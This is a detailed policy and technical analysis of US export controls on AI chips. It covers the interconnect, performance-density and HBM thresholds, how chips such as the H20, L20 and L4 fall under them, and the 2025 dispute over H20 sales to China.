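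DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks, about 15 per cent of the chip, to manage all this traffic. It also had to write low-level code to keep those blocks from interfering with the rest.

Each chip averaged a respectable 432 trillion operations per second in training, or 43.7 per cent of its 16-bit peak. That percentage somewhat overstates how efficiently the system used its chips, because DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. The pipeline bubble took up about two of the roughly 20 seconds in each training step.

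The export rules explain only part of this. Nvidia slowed the links inside the server, but the network between servers still ran at 50 GB/s per network card, as it would have with H100s and the same network cards. Most of DeepSeek's best-known methods deal with that network, including limiting each token to four servers, sending tokens as 8-bit numbers and overlapping communication with calculation. All three would have been useful on H100s too.

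NVLink had some capacity to spare. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink could pass each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing a delay. The model needed only two per server, because each token's eight experts were spread over four servers.

Because of the slower NVLink, DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism and had to save memory and do extra programming to manage without it. Measuring the penalty as a percentage would require repeating the training run on H100s. DeepSeek's experience suggests that much of the penalty was extra engineering time, and a less skilled team would probably have lost more speed.

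### Whether to limit interconnect at all

A week after BIS released the new rule, *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, argued for removing the bandwidth condition. Because the old test restricted only chips that met both conditions, companies could reduce bandwidth slightly and keep nearly the same performance in real AI work. Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China this way. Removing the bandwidth condition blocked both chips and, according to the analysis, several from Intel and AMD.

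The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave similar reasons in the 2023 rule, saying it had learned of chips outside the 2022 control that offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The condition had also been hard to apply. One commenter asked how the aggregate transfer rate was defined and how to add it up over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. Clarke reported that the chip manufacturer TSMC had stopped work on a processor for the Chinese company Biren while it tried to determine whether the design exceeded the limits.

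"Nearly the same performance" is probably too strong as a general description. It fits jobs that run on one chip or exchange data mainly over the network, but it fits tensor parallelism poorly, and DeepSeek's engineers describe the NVLink cut as a significant challenge. They still trained a leading model on the slower chips, which supports the main point that limiting interconnect bandwidth alone did not keep buyers from training advanced AI.

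The bandwidth condition was sensible because it separated chips built to work in large groups from fast chips that mostly work alone. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip exceeds the processing threshold, but it has no NVLink, so the 2022 test did not cover it. Once BIS removed the condition, it needed other ways to deal with gaming chips. It added a criterion based on whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centres, and it required companies to notify it before exporting a few high-end gaming products to China and other arms-embargoed countries.

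Requiring both conditions also kept network equipment outside the control. DeepSeek's InfiniBand switches have 64 ports that each carry 400 gigabits per second. That totals 3,200 GB/s each way, or 6,400 GB/s under the rule's method of counting both directions, which is more than ten times the 2022 threshold. A control on bandwidth alone would have covered the chips inside switches like these, which move data rather than train models, unless BIS had exempted them.

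The case for an interconnect limit is stronger if the limit supplements the processing threshold by covering chips that fall below it. Patel and colleagues point out that a designer could build a powerful AI supercomputer from chips that are each under the processing threshold, provided the links between them are fast. BIS instead addressed this risk through performance density, which measures the chip's silicon and not its links. A chip that passes the current tests can therefore have links of any speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market after the revision, has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, which is more than the H800 it replaced had.

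Fast links also matter more for running models than they did in 2022. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* works through an example in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token consists of about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts. The numbers take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back, so the chip has to move:

32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers × 3 bytes = about 6 million bytes

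At 50 GB/s, the transfer takes 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two batches, so each layer takes twice as long, and the model's 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. This limits a user to about 67 tokens per second. At the GB200's 900 GB/s, the transfer takes 6.7 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. These are theoretical ceilings that assume calculation never causes a delay, and DeepSeek had not tested the faster one. But reasoning models and reinforcement learning both generate many tokens, so a government that wanted to slow either one would have some reason to reconsider interconnect bandwidth.

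That would not justify bringing back the 2022 test. Because the test covered only chips that met both conditions, manufacturers could easily exempt their most powerful chips. Any new interconnect limit would have to cover additional chips without exempting those that already exceed the processing threshold.

### Misreadings of the interconnect rule

Tom's Hardware got the direction of the 2022 limit wrong in its article on the H800. It wrote that the rules limited exports of chips with transfer rates below 600 GB/s, but the condition applied at 600 GB/s and above, which is why Nvidia lowered the H800's rate. The article also left out the processing score, so a reader might conclude that any chip with fast links needed a licence.

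Clarke's account includes both conditions but gives the second as 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, which is only one way to reach 4,800.

Another mistake is to apply the 600 GB/s limit to exports after 17 November 2023, when the revised entry took effect. The limit cannot explain the design of the H20 or any later chip. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth but does not limit it.

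The most confusing error comes from BIS itself. In the preamble to the 2023 rule, BIS responds to public comments by topic. Under Topic 21, it tells a commenter who wanted the transfer rate defined that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" (an ECCN is an entry's code on the control list) and that the new technical notes will make the parameter clearer. But the revised entry, printed later in the same document, contains no transfer rate, and neither do its technical notes, which define TPP and performance density.

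The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release issued the same day as the rule, confirms that the omission was deliberate. It lists the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" among the changes and attributes it to public comments, recent technology and a review of the old rule's effect on national security. The preamble only explains the rule, and exporters are bound by the amended text of the control list, so a chip's transfer rate does not affect whether it falls under 3A090.

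The reply under Topic 21 would have been correct for entry 3A991.p, the lighter control on less powerful chips, which kept its own transfer-rate threshold of 150 GB/s in 2023. That entry covers a chip that meets either this threshold or 8 trillion operations per second, so a chip that calculates fast enough is covered even if its links are slowed. The A800 and H800 were therefore still on the control list in 2022, but under an entry that did not require a licence for ordinary sales to China.

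## Performance density and the 2023 revision

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect condition but kept a limit on the speed of each chip. Buyers can get around such a limit by ordering more chips. Four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each have a combined TPP of 16,000, slightly more than an H100's 15,830, yet each is below the 4,800 threshold. The 2023 rule describes this workaround as buying a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that together would be as powerful as restricted ones. BIS added performance density to the tests to prevent it.

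CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600. Doing only that would have been easier but, in CSET's view, would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. For example, Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000. BIS therefore made 1,600 the floor. Above it, density and the chip's intended market help decide which chips need a licence.

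### Speed per square millimetre

The formula is short:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the combined area, in square millimetres, of all the chip's logic dies that have non-planar transistors. A planar transistor is flat, and the gate that turns it on and off sits on top. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current stands up as a fin or runs through the gate, so the gate can control it from several sides. According to CSET, chipmakers typically use non-planar transistors at process nodes of 16 nanometres and below, the nodes used for practically every current AI processor.

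Each such die counts in full, including its caches (small, fast memories built into the processor). Separate memory stacks do not count, even when in the same package. Commerce Department official Thea Rozman Kendler clarified both points at a briefing in November 2023.

Density helps counter the small-chips workaround because it stays the same when a maker divides a design into smaller chips. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia divided the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be about 6.0.

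Area is also a rough guide to how advanced a chip is and what it costs to make. Foundries process whole wafers, so a chip with twice the area uses at least twice as much of a wafer. More advanced processes and designs fit more calculation into the same space, and CSET notes that they usually also save energy and make it cheaper to train large models. A TPP of 15,830 takes 814 square millimetres of silicon at the H100's density of 19.4, and about 4,950 at a density of 3.2. A buyer restricted to chips of the lower density can still reach the same total, but needs about six times as much silicon, and usually more electricity and servers.

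However, a chip's price differs from the cost of making it. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, but Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it offers only 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar. The financial penalty for buying the weaker chip is therefore much smaller than the gap in speed.

### The thresholds

The 2023 text of 3A090 has four tests, and a data-centre chip needs to meet only one of them to be in the entry.

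| Test | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph .a is for the most powerful data-centre chips. Paragraph .b is for weaker ones that, in BIS's view, a sufficiently well-resourced buyer could still use to train large AI systems. It is easier to classify a chip by starting with its TPP and then looking up its density:

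| TPP | Outside 3A090 | In 3A090.b | In 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Below 3.2 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

A data-centre chip can therefore stay outside the entry by having a TPP below 1,600 or by spreading a moderate TPP over a large area of silicon. The area required doubles at a TPP of 2,400, from 750 square millimetres just below that point to more than 1,500.

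As worded, paragraphs .a and .b overlap, which the second table does not show. The second test in .b has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 qualifies under both. The overlap does not help the chip's maker, because the licence exception for .b chips excludes any data-centre chip that also meets the parameters of .a.

Del Sozzo and colleagues call these thresholds "the 2025 regulations" because they used the January 2025 version of the entry, but BIS set the processor thresholds in October 2023.

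### Where real chips fall

The table below applies the tests to eight Nvidia products, using Nvidia's published die areas. The L20 and L2 are data-centre cards for the Chinese market, and their TPPs come from reported speeds of 119.5 and 96.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The L20 shares its die design with the RTX 4090, and the L2 shares its design with the L4.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Position |
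|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Outside |
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Outside |
| L4 | about 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Outside |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, but eligible for an exception |

The A100's TPP alone puts it in .a, so its density doesn't affect its status. But the 5.92 threshold is only about 2 per cent below the A100's density, so a smaller chip with the same density would also be in .a, unless its TPP were less than a third of the A100's.

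The H20 has to avoid all four tests:

1. Its TPP of 2,368 is below 4,800, so it doesn't meet the first test in .a.
2. Its density of 2.9 is below 5.92, so it doesn't meet the second.
3. Its density is within the range for the first test in .b, but its TPP is 32 points short of the required 2,400.
4. Its TPP is high enough for the second test in .b, but its density is below 3.2.

The H20 would be in .b if it were just 1.4 per cent faster, or if the same performance came from a die of 740 square millimetres or less. Nvidia used the H100's full-size die for the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. That large die is part of the reason the H20 is exportable under these tests.

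The L20 and the L4 show the effect of area more clearly, because their speeds are almost the same. The L4 has a small die and a density of 6.6, so it needs a regular licence. The L20 has a die about twice the size and a density of 3.1, so it falls outside the entry. The L2 uses the L4's die but is about 20 per cent slower, which puts its TPP below 1,600, so its density doesn't matter.

### The prediction that Nvidia had no way round

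A week after BIS released the rule, Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not design another chip for China, even from scratch. They thought the density rule would force Nvidia back to something like the V100, and that adding blank silicon would not help because the regulation accounted for it. Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of the H20, L20 and L2, all three just inside the limits.

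Applicable die area includes the whole area of a non-planar logic die, with no deduction for parts that are empty or switched off, so the point about blank silicon was wrong. Nvidia also didn't need a new design, since it could limit the speed of a large existing die.

The comparison with the V100 is more accurate. The H20's TPP is only 18 per cent higher than the V100's, so the rule did limit the peak speed of Nvidia's exportable data-centre chips to roughly the 2017 level. The H20 is still far more useful than a V100, mainly because it has much faster memory and links, which neither TPP nor density measures.

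In the same October analysis, Patel and colleagues also called the rule surprisingly strict because it covered the L4, which they considered well below the level that even advocates of tough restrictions on China wanted to control. This seems fair for a single card, but BIS was concerned about what a buyer could do with many of them. About eight L4s match the TPP of an H100 using roughly three times the silicon, while eight L20s provide a similar TPP using about six times the silicon.

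### Gaming cards and the notification exception

BIS exempted chips from 3A090 entirely if their TPP is below 4,800 and their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. The aim was to keep the new density tests from covering more and more consumer chips as they improve. 3A090 therefore covers a gaming chip only if its TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever its density.

The RTX 4090 is about 10 per cent above that threshold, so it has fallen under 3A090.a since BIS dropped the interconnect condition, and it would be covered even without its high density of 8.7.

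Patel and colleagues suggested that some readers of the rule might also consider the RTX 4080 controlled. They gave its speed as 320 trillion operations per second, with 8-bit inputs and a 16-bit running total. The rule multiplies speed by the bit length of the inputs, which on their figure gives 2,560, so the card is exempt. Multiplying by 16 instead would give 5,120, which is over the threshold. A data-centre version with the same die, about 379 square millimetres, would have a performance density of 6.8 and need a regular licence.

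A lot therefore depends on what "designed or marketed" means. CSET expects BIS and compliance lawyers to look at whether a chip has data-centre features, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and at how its maker describes it in datasheets and press releases. A maker can change its marketing without changing the chip, and the data-centre L20 and consumer RTX 4090 already share a die design. BIS recognised that the definition needed work and asked for comments on how to make it more specific.

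Chip factories have also had more difficulty relying on the exemption since January 2025, when BIS introduced a presumption that the chips are controlled. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, this presumption also treats the chips as marketed for data centres. A factory can overcome the presumption with, for example, a statement from an approved designer.

BIS created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for chips that are in 3A090 but raise less concern. It covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b, but not those in 3A090.a, and gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090. Before shipping to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, the seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to review the plan with other agencies and can require a licence. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 extra licence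 applications from the rest of the rule.

In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected and clarified the notification rules. A notification must now include the chip's TPP, its performance density, and documents showing what the chip was designed for and how it is marketed. One notification can cover several shipments of the same item to the same user. BIS also split off a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, for shipments that need no notification, such as an RTX 4090 going to a Vietnamese company in Vietnam.

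The correction made one of CSET's 2023 examples out of date. Sending an RTX 4090 to Baidu's subsidiary in Vietnam has required a notification since April 2024, because the requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. CSET also wrote that non-data-centre chips never require a regular licence. That is too strong, because BIS can reject a notification and the exception does not override most controls on particular users and uses.

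BIS fixed a gap in the rules for computers at the same time. The 2023 rule put computers containing .a chips in entry 4A090, but BIS had accidentally left out those containing .b chips.

### Larger dies, several dies and old dies

A maker can lower a chip's performance density by using a larger die, as the L20 shows. Caches count towards the die area, so a designer could fill the extra space with cache, which often also makes the chip faster on real workloads. The rule therefore adds to the reasons engineers already have for including more cache.

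Die size has a practical limit, though, because standard lithography machines, which print the circuits, expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, or 858 square millimetres. That is enough area to keep a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 outside 3A090, but a chip with a higher TPP would need 1,500 square millimetres. The H20 is therefore close to the fastest data-centre chip that anyone can build on a single normal die without entering 3A090.

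Joining dies does little to raise that ceiling. Two dies the size of the H20's have a combined area of 1,628 square millimetres, so their combined TPP has to stay under about 2,605 to keep the density below 1.6. That is only 10 per cent more than the TPP of one H20, so a maker would do better to sell two H20s.

Splitting a fast chip into several dies does not avoid the controls either, because exporters add up both TPP and area across the whole package or board. Adding more of the same chip to a board raises its TPP but leaves its density unchanged, so the board eventually crosses a threshold. Two L2s on one board would have a TPP of 3,088 and a density of 5.2, which would put the board in .b. Four would have a TPP of 6,176, which would put it in .a.

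Dies made with planar transistors, an older design, do not count toward the applicable area. For example, a chip might get a TPP of 2,000 from a modern die of 400 square millimetres and have a planar die of the same size in its package to handle communication. Only the modern die counts, so the density is 5.0 and the chip is in .b. If both dies counted, the density would be 2.5 and the chip would be outside the entry. Without this restriction, a maker could lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon from an old factory to the package.

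Performance density is undefined for a chip made entirely with planar transistors, because its applicable area is zero. BIS's technical notes don't cover this case. The sensible reading is that the density tests don't apply but the 4,800 TPP threshold still does, because TPP includes every processing unit regardless of transistor type. The question rarely comes up, since it is hard to reach a TPP of 1,600 with transistors that old.

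### How much of the small-chips problem remains

BIS overstates the effect of performance density when it writes in the preamble that the metric "prevents" the small-chips workaround. Seven H20s or eleven L2s have more combined TPP than one H100. Entry 4A090 does not cover a server with eight H20s, because it covers a computer only if at least one of its chips individually meets the limits.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume governments can stop restricted buyers from combining lower-performance chips, but that the controls themselves provide no way to do so. This is true of chips outside 3A090, but it understates the effect of the density tests, which removed the most efficient small chips from the unlicensed market. The chips still available without a license need far more silicon for the same speed, which makes combining them more expensive,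 though a government or large company may be willing to pay.

Gaming cards are another gap in the rule, because a buyer can order any number of cards with a TPP below 4,800, whatever their performance density. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the US criteria to define an AI chip, and warns that this definition would fail if people learned to pool gaming chips effectively for a training run. Cryptocurrency miners have pooled their hardware for years. According to the paper, whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a very large pool. Slow links make such pools inefficient for training today, but better training methods could change that even if the chips stayed the same.

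*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) recommends that the United States monitor the papers, code and models that Chinese laboratories publish, to learn how much performance they get from uncontrolled chips. Better software can make the same H20s or gaming cards more productive without changing their TPP or performance density.

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asked for ideas on restricting how chips combine instead of each chip's speed or density. In its example, a product could contain up to 256 AI processors with fast links among them, but could exchange data with anything outside at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to recognise the others in their group, with the keys stored in tamper-proof hardware. Such a product could train small and medium-sized models but would be of little use in a huge cluster,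 and BIS suggested exempting it from 3A090. This approach would target the small-chips problem more directly than a density limit does, but it would depend on hardware that resists tampering by a determined owner. Density is easier to check because anyone can calculate it from a chip's datasheet and die area.

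## Memory bandwidth, capacity and the H20 dispute

Neither TPP nor performance density measures a chip's memory, an omission that matters most for Nvidia's H20. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth is about 19 per cent higher and its memory capacity is 20 per cent larger. It is therefore better than the H100 for some work and far worse for other work. The 2025 dispute over whether China should be able to buy the H20 brought memory bandwidth into US policy on finished AI chips.

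### How high-bandwidth memory works

Ordinary memory chips sit on a circuit board a short distance from the processor and connect to it over a small number of very fast wires. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses many slower wires instead. The manufacturer stacks layers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and joins them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. Because the stack shares a package with the processor, it is close enough for a very wide connection. In HBM3, the generation in the H100, each stack has 1,024 data lines, and each line can carry up to 6.4 billion bits per second:

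1,024 × 6.4 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte = about 819 GB/s

Gaming cards use GDDR memory, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as slower but cheaper. A GDDR chip has only 32 data lines, so the RTX 4090 needs 12 chips to reach about 1,000 GB/s.

Capacity is the amount of data the memory can hold, and bandwidth is how fast the processor can read or write it. Adding another memory stack raises both. The H100 has five working stacks of 16 GB each, for a total of 80 GB and 3,350 GB/s. The H20 has six, which gives it 96 GB and 4,000 GB/s. Adding layers to a stack raises only its capacity, because the number of data lines stays the same, so capacity and bandwidth can grow at different rates. The H200, with newer memory, has 76 per cent more capacity than the H100 but only 43 per cent more bandwidth.

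Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a single chip. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for one H100 or one H20. It would just fit in the H200's 141 gigabytes, with almost no room left for users' data.

### The December 2024 control on HBM

BIS first controlled HBM as a component in its December 2024 rule, which added paragraph .c to entry 3A090. The paragraph covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This density is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack, or of the package if the stack is in one.

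An HBM3 stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so at 819 GB/s its bandwidth density is about 6.8 GB/s per square millimetre. Each memory chip on an RTX 4090 delivers 84 GB/s from a package of about 170 square millimetres, for a density of 0.5. The threshold falls in the wide gap between the two technologies. Capacity doesn't enter the calculation, so removing layers would not exempt a stack. To avoid control, the maker would have to slow a stack of that size to 240 GB/s, less than the previous generation, HBM2, could deliver.

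The HBM control affects companies that build their own AI chips, such as Huawei. It does not cover HBM that shares a package with a processor. This exemption has some logic, since a buyer cannot take the memory out of an H20 and attach it to another chip. But it meant that a Chinese company needed a licence to buy one stack of HBM and, until April 2025, could buy an H20 containing six stacks without a licence.

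### The roofline model

How much memory bandwidth matters depends on how much arithmetic a job involves for each byte it reads. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity and measure it in FLOP per byte. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed a chip can reach on a given job:

Attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, the result looks like a roof that slopes up and then goes flat. On the slope, the chip is waiting for data. On the flat part, it is calculating as fast as it can. The bend comes where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. At 16 bits:

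- H100: 989.4 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second = 295 FLOP per byte
- H20: 148 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 4.0 trillion bytes per second = 37 FLOP per byte

For a job below 37 FLOP per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips and the H20 is 19 per cent faster. Above 295, calculation speed limits both and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. Between those points, the H20 is already at its peak calculation speed while the H100 keeps getting faster as intensity rises, and the two are equally fast at about 44 FLOP per byte. The H20 is therefore faster only at low intensities, and by at most 19 per cent. Real chips fall short of both limits, but the model is good enough to predict which chip will be faster and roughly by how much.

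### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Each request to a language model involves two kinds of work, which fall on opposite sides of those bends. A model with 30 billion 16-bit weights takes up 60 gigabytes, so it fits in either chip's memory. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 60 billion FLOP.

The chip has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process all the tokens together and use each weight it reads for every token. A 2,000-token prompt takes 120 trillion FLOP and 60 gigabytes of memory reads, or 2,000 FLOP per byte, so calculation speed is the limit on both chips.

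The model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, the chip must therefore read all 60 gigabytes from memory for each token to do 60 billion FLOP, or 1 FLOP per byte. The H100 uses about 0.3 per cent of its peak computing speed, and the H20 generates tokens faster because its memory is faster.

| Work for a single user | H100 | H20 |
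|---|---|---|
| Read a 2,000-token prompt | 0.12 seconds | 0.81 seconds |
| Write a 500-token answer | 9.0 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Both | 9.1 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| Read a 20,000-token prompt and write a 500-token answer | 10.2 seconds | 15.6 seconds |

In this example the H20 finishes first as long as the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens about a short question suits it well. A tool that reads a long contract and returns one paragraph does not. (The table leaves out the extra arithmetic of relating the tokens in a long prompt to each other, which would favour the H100 further.)

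### How batch size changes the answer

Few companies give a whole chip to one user. They group requests into a batch that shares each reading of the weights. At 16 bits, the arithmetic intensity of generation is then roughly equal to the number of users: 32 users make it 32 FLOP per byte. For the same model, the roofline gives these totals:

| Users in the batch | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second | Faster chip |
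|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 67 | H20, by 19% |
| 32 | 1,790 | 2,130 | H20, by 19% |
| 44 | 2,460 | 2,470 | About equal |
| 64 | 3,570 | 2,470 | H100, by 45% |
| 256 | 14,300 | 2,470 | H100, 5.8 times as fast |

The H20's total throughput stops rising after 37 simultaneous users, while the H100's keeps rising until nearly 300. Moving to 8-bit numbers doubles both chips' peak computing rates and halves the data they have to read, so both run twice as fast and the H100 overtakes the H20 at the same number of users as before.

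These figures favour the H100 for a busy provider, but they don't account for long conversations, which keep batches small. The model stores numbers it has calculated for earlier tokens, known as the key-value (KV) cache, to avoid recalculating them. Somala explains in *Ban the H20*, an essay from early 2025, that the cache grows with every token and that the chip has to read all of it to produce the next one. Users can share the weights, but each needs a separate cache, so a bigger batch means more data to read as well as more arithmetic.

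The cache also makes capacity matter. Suppose each user has a conversation of 10,000 tokens with a cache of 2 gigabytes, a plausible size for this model. After loading the weights, the H100 has 20 gigabytes left, enough for 10 users, and the H20 has 36 gigabytes, enough for 18. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory, so the H100 produces about 420 tokens per second and the H20 about 750. The H20's lead grows from 19 per cent to almost 80 per cent, mainly because of its extra capacity. Splitting the model between two chips of the same type leaves more room for the cache on each and cuts the lead to about 30 per cent, ignoring any delay from the links between them.

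Software can reverse the ranking again. According to Somala, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention technique shrinks the cache by more than 90 per cent. With a cache a tenth of the size, the H100 in the example could serve 100 users and the H20 could serve 180. At that load, processing speed would limit the H20, and the H100 would be about 70 per cent faster.

Somala also reports that chips typically use about 10 per cent of their peak speed when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training. The roofline model predicts 10 per cent for an H100 at a batch size of about 30, which is within the range where the H20 outperforms it. Chips lose speed for other reasons too, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the conditions that favour the H20 are fairly common.

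### Neither weak nor simply better

The best-known claim about the H20 dates from November 2023, when Patel and colleagues wrote that it was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. Nvidia had only samples then, so the figure was probably estimated from the specifications. It is very close to the H20's 19 per cent advantage in memory bandwidth.

Somala writes that the H20 generates 20 per cent more tokens per second than the H100 at peak, with a 25 per cent shorter wait between tokens, at low batch sizes. The difference in bandwidth explains a wait only about 16 per cent shorter, so the rest must come from something else in the comparison. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, left out these conditions and wrote that the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. That is true of generating tokens for a few dozen users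 or fewer, but not of reading prompts, where the H20 runs at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, or of large batches with short conversations.

The opposite mistake is to judge the H20 by its TPP alone. The B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only twice its memory bandwidth (8,000 GB/s against 4,000 GB/s). An analyst who used the TPP ratio to estimate how far behind Chinese companies would be in serving chatbots would greatly overestimate the gap.

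### The case for stopping H20 sales

Opponents of the sales argued that the rules had targeted the wrong activity. In 2022, developers improved models mainly by training them on more data with more chips, and running the finished model was separate from training. By 2025, training itself involved a lot of generation, partly because developers used models to write training data, and reasoning models gave better answers when they could generate more tokens first. Somala also cited AI agents and automated research, and argued that a small lead in running models could compound.

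IFP cited reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. It described this as more than six times the size of Colossus, the xAI data centre in Tennessee that was then the largest AI cluster. That ratio compares the number of chips, and is not a good estimate of relative TPP or memory bandwidth. Colossus had about 200,000 chips of a much faster kind. The H20 order had about the same total TPP as 200,000 H100s, but about eight times the total memory bandwidth.

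Somala considered delay harmful because chips stay useful for running models long after they become outdated for training. A chip one generation old might still deliver 60 to 70 per cent of the current generation's performance. The specifications support this, as the larger-memory version of the A100 has 61 per cent of the H100's memory bandwidth but only 32 per cent of its TPP. H20s sold in 2025 could therefore still be generating tokens many years later.

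IFP also argued that each H20 took up manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American buyer, since Nvidia could sell every chip it made.

### The case for allowing them

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* set out the strongest argument for the sales without fully endorsing it. American controls had aimed to keep China from developing the most advanced models, and officials had repeatedly said they were not trying to hold back its economy. China's AI strategy relies on using AI throughout that economy, which takes a great deal of inference, so Beijing would see a ban on inference chips as a new and much broader policy. If the United States was already ahead, it had little reason to provoke China, which might respond by restricting raw materials, carrying out sabotage or even speeding up its plans for Taiwan.

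Leicht also argued that selling Nvidia chips to China delays a Chinese alternative, because companies that can buy H20s have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. On this view, China will eventually make enough chips of its own whatever the US does, so the sales affect only a few years.

Leicht objected that every H20 in a Chinese data centre frees a Huawei chip for sale abroad, where it competes with American products. Others proposed renting H20 computing power to Chinese companies from data centres outside China, but Leicht doubted that Beijing would accept a service that Washington could switch off.

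Much of the disagreement is about whether the H20 is only a chip for running models. Leicht's claim that a country with nothing but H20s could not build a competitive frontier model seems too strong. Matching the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, around 1 per cent of the reported order. IFP also found signs that Tencent had used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model, though the published instructions covered only the final stage of training. Training on H20s is expensive and uses a lot of power, but a large company could do it. Leicht's point about how Beijing would interpret a ban does not depend on whether H20s can train frontier models, and is harder to test.

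In 2025 the Chinese government warned companies against using the H20, and in 2026 it restricted imports of the more powerful H200. These actions complicate both arguments because they suggest that the government, at least, values independence from American chips more than either side assumed.

### The April 2025 letters

BIS could stop the sales without a new rule by sending the company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on particular exports without changing the control list. IFP urged it to send one based on the existing end-use control for supercomputers in China. That control defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaFLOP/s (200,000 trillion FLOP/s) of single-precision, or 32-bit, performance within 41,600 cubic feet.

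IFP divided this figure by 74 trillion FLOP/s per H20 and concluded that about 2,700 chips would make a supercomputer. The three buyers would have had to spread their order over almost 500 separate clusters to stay within the rules. IFP also estimated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large on so few chips, and thought the company had probably used more.

The 74 trillion FLOP/s figure is the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia format that drops 13 of each number's 32 bits before multiplying. Its speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 44 trillion FLOP/s, which raises the limit to about 4,500 chips. The order would still have filled nearly 300 clusters of that size, so the argument based on the order's size still holds. The evidence against Tencent is weaker, because 4,500 chips could have trained the model in roughly two to five months.

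Shortly after IFP published its case, Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed a licence requirement. IFP's note on the news says the government told Nvidia that the exports violated the supercomputer control, but Nvidia's filing referred only to a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to the filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

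BIS does not publish these letters, so the exact limits reported by the press and analysts lack the authority of a published control parameter. The letters also did not change 3A090, so anyone who applied its tests to an H20 after April 2025 would have found no licence requirement, even though Nvidia was subject to one.

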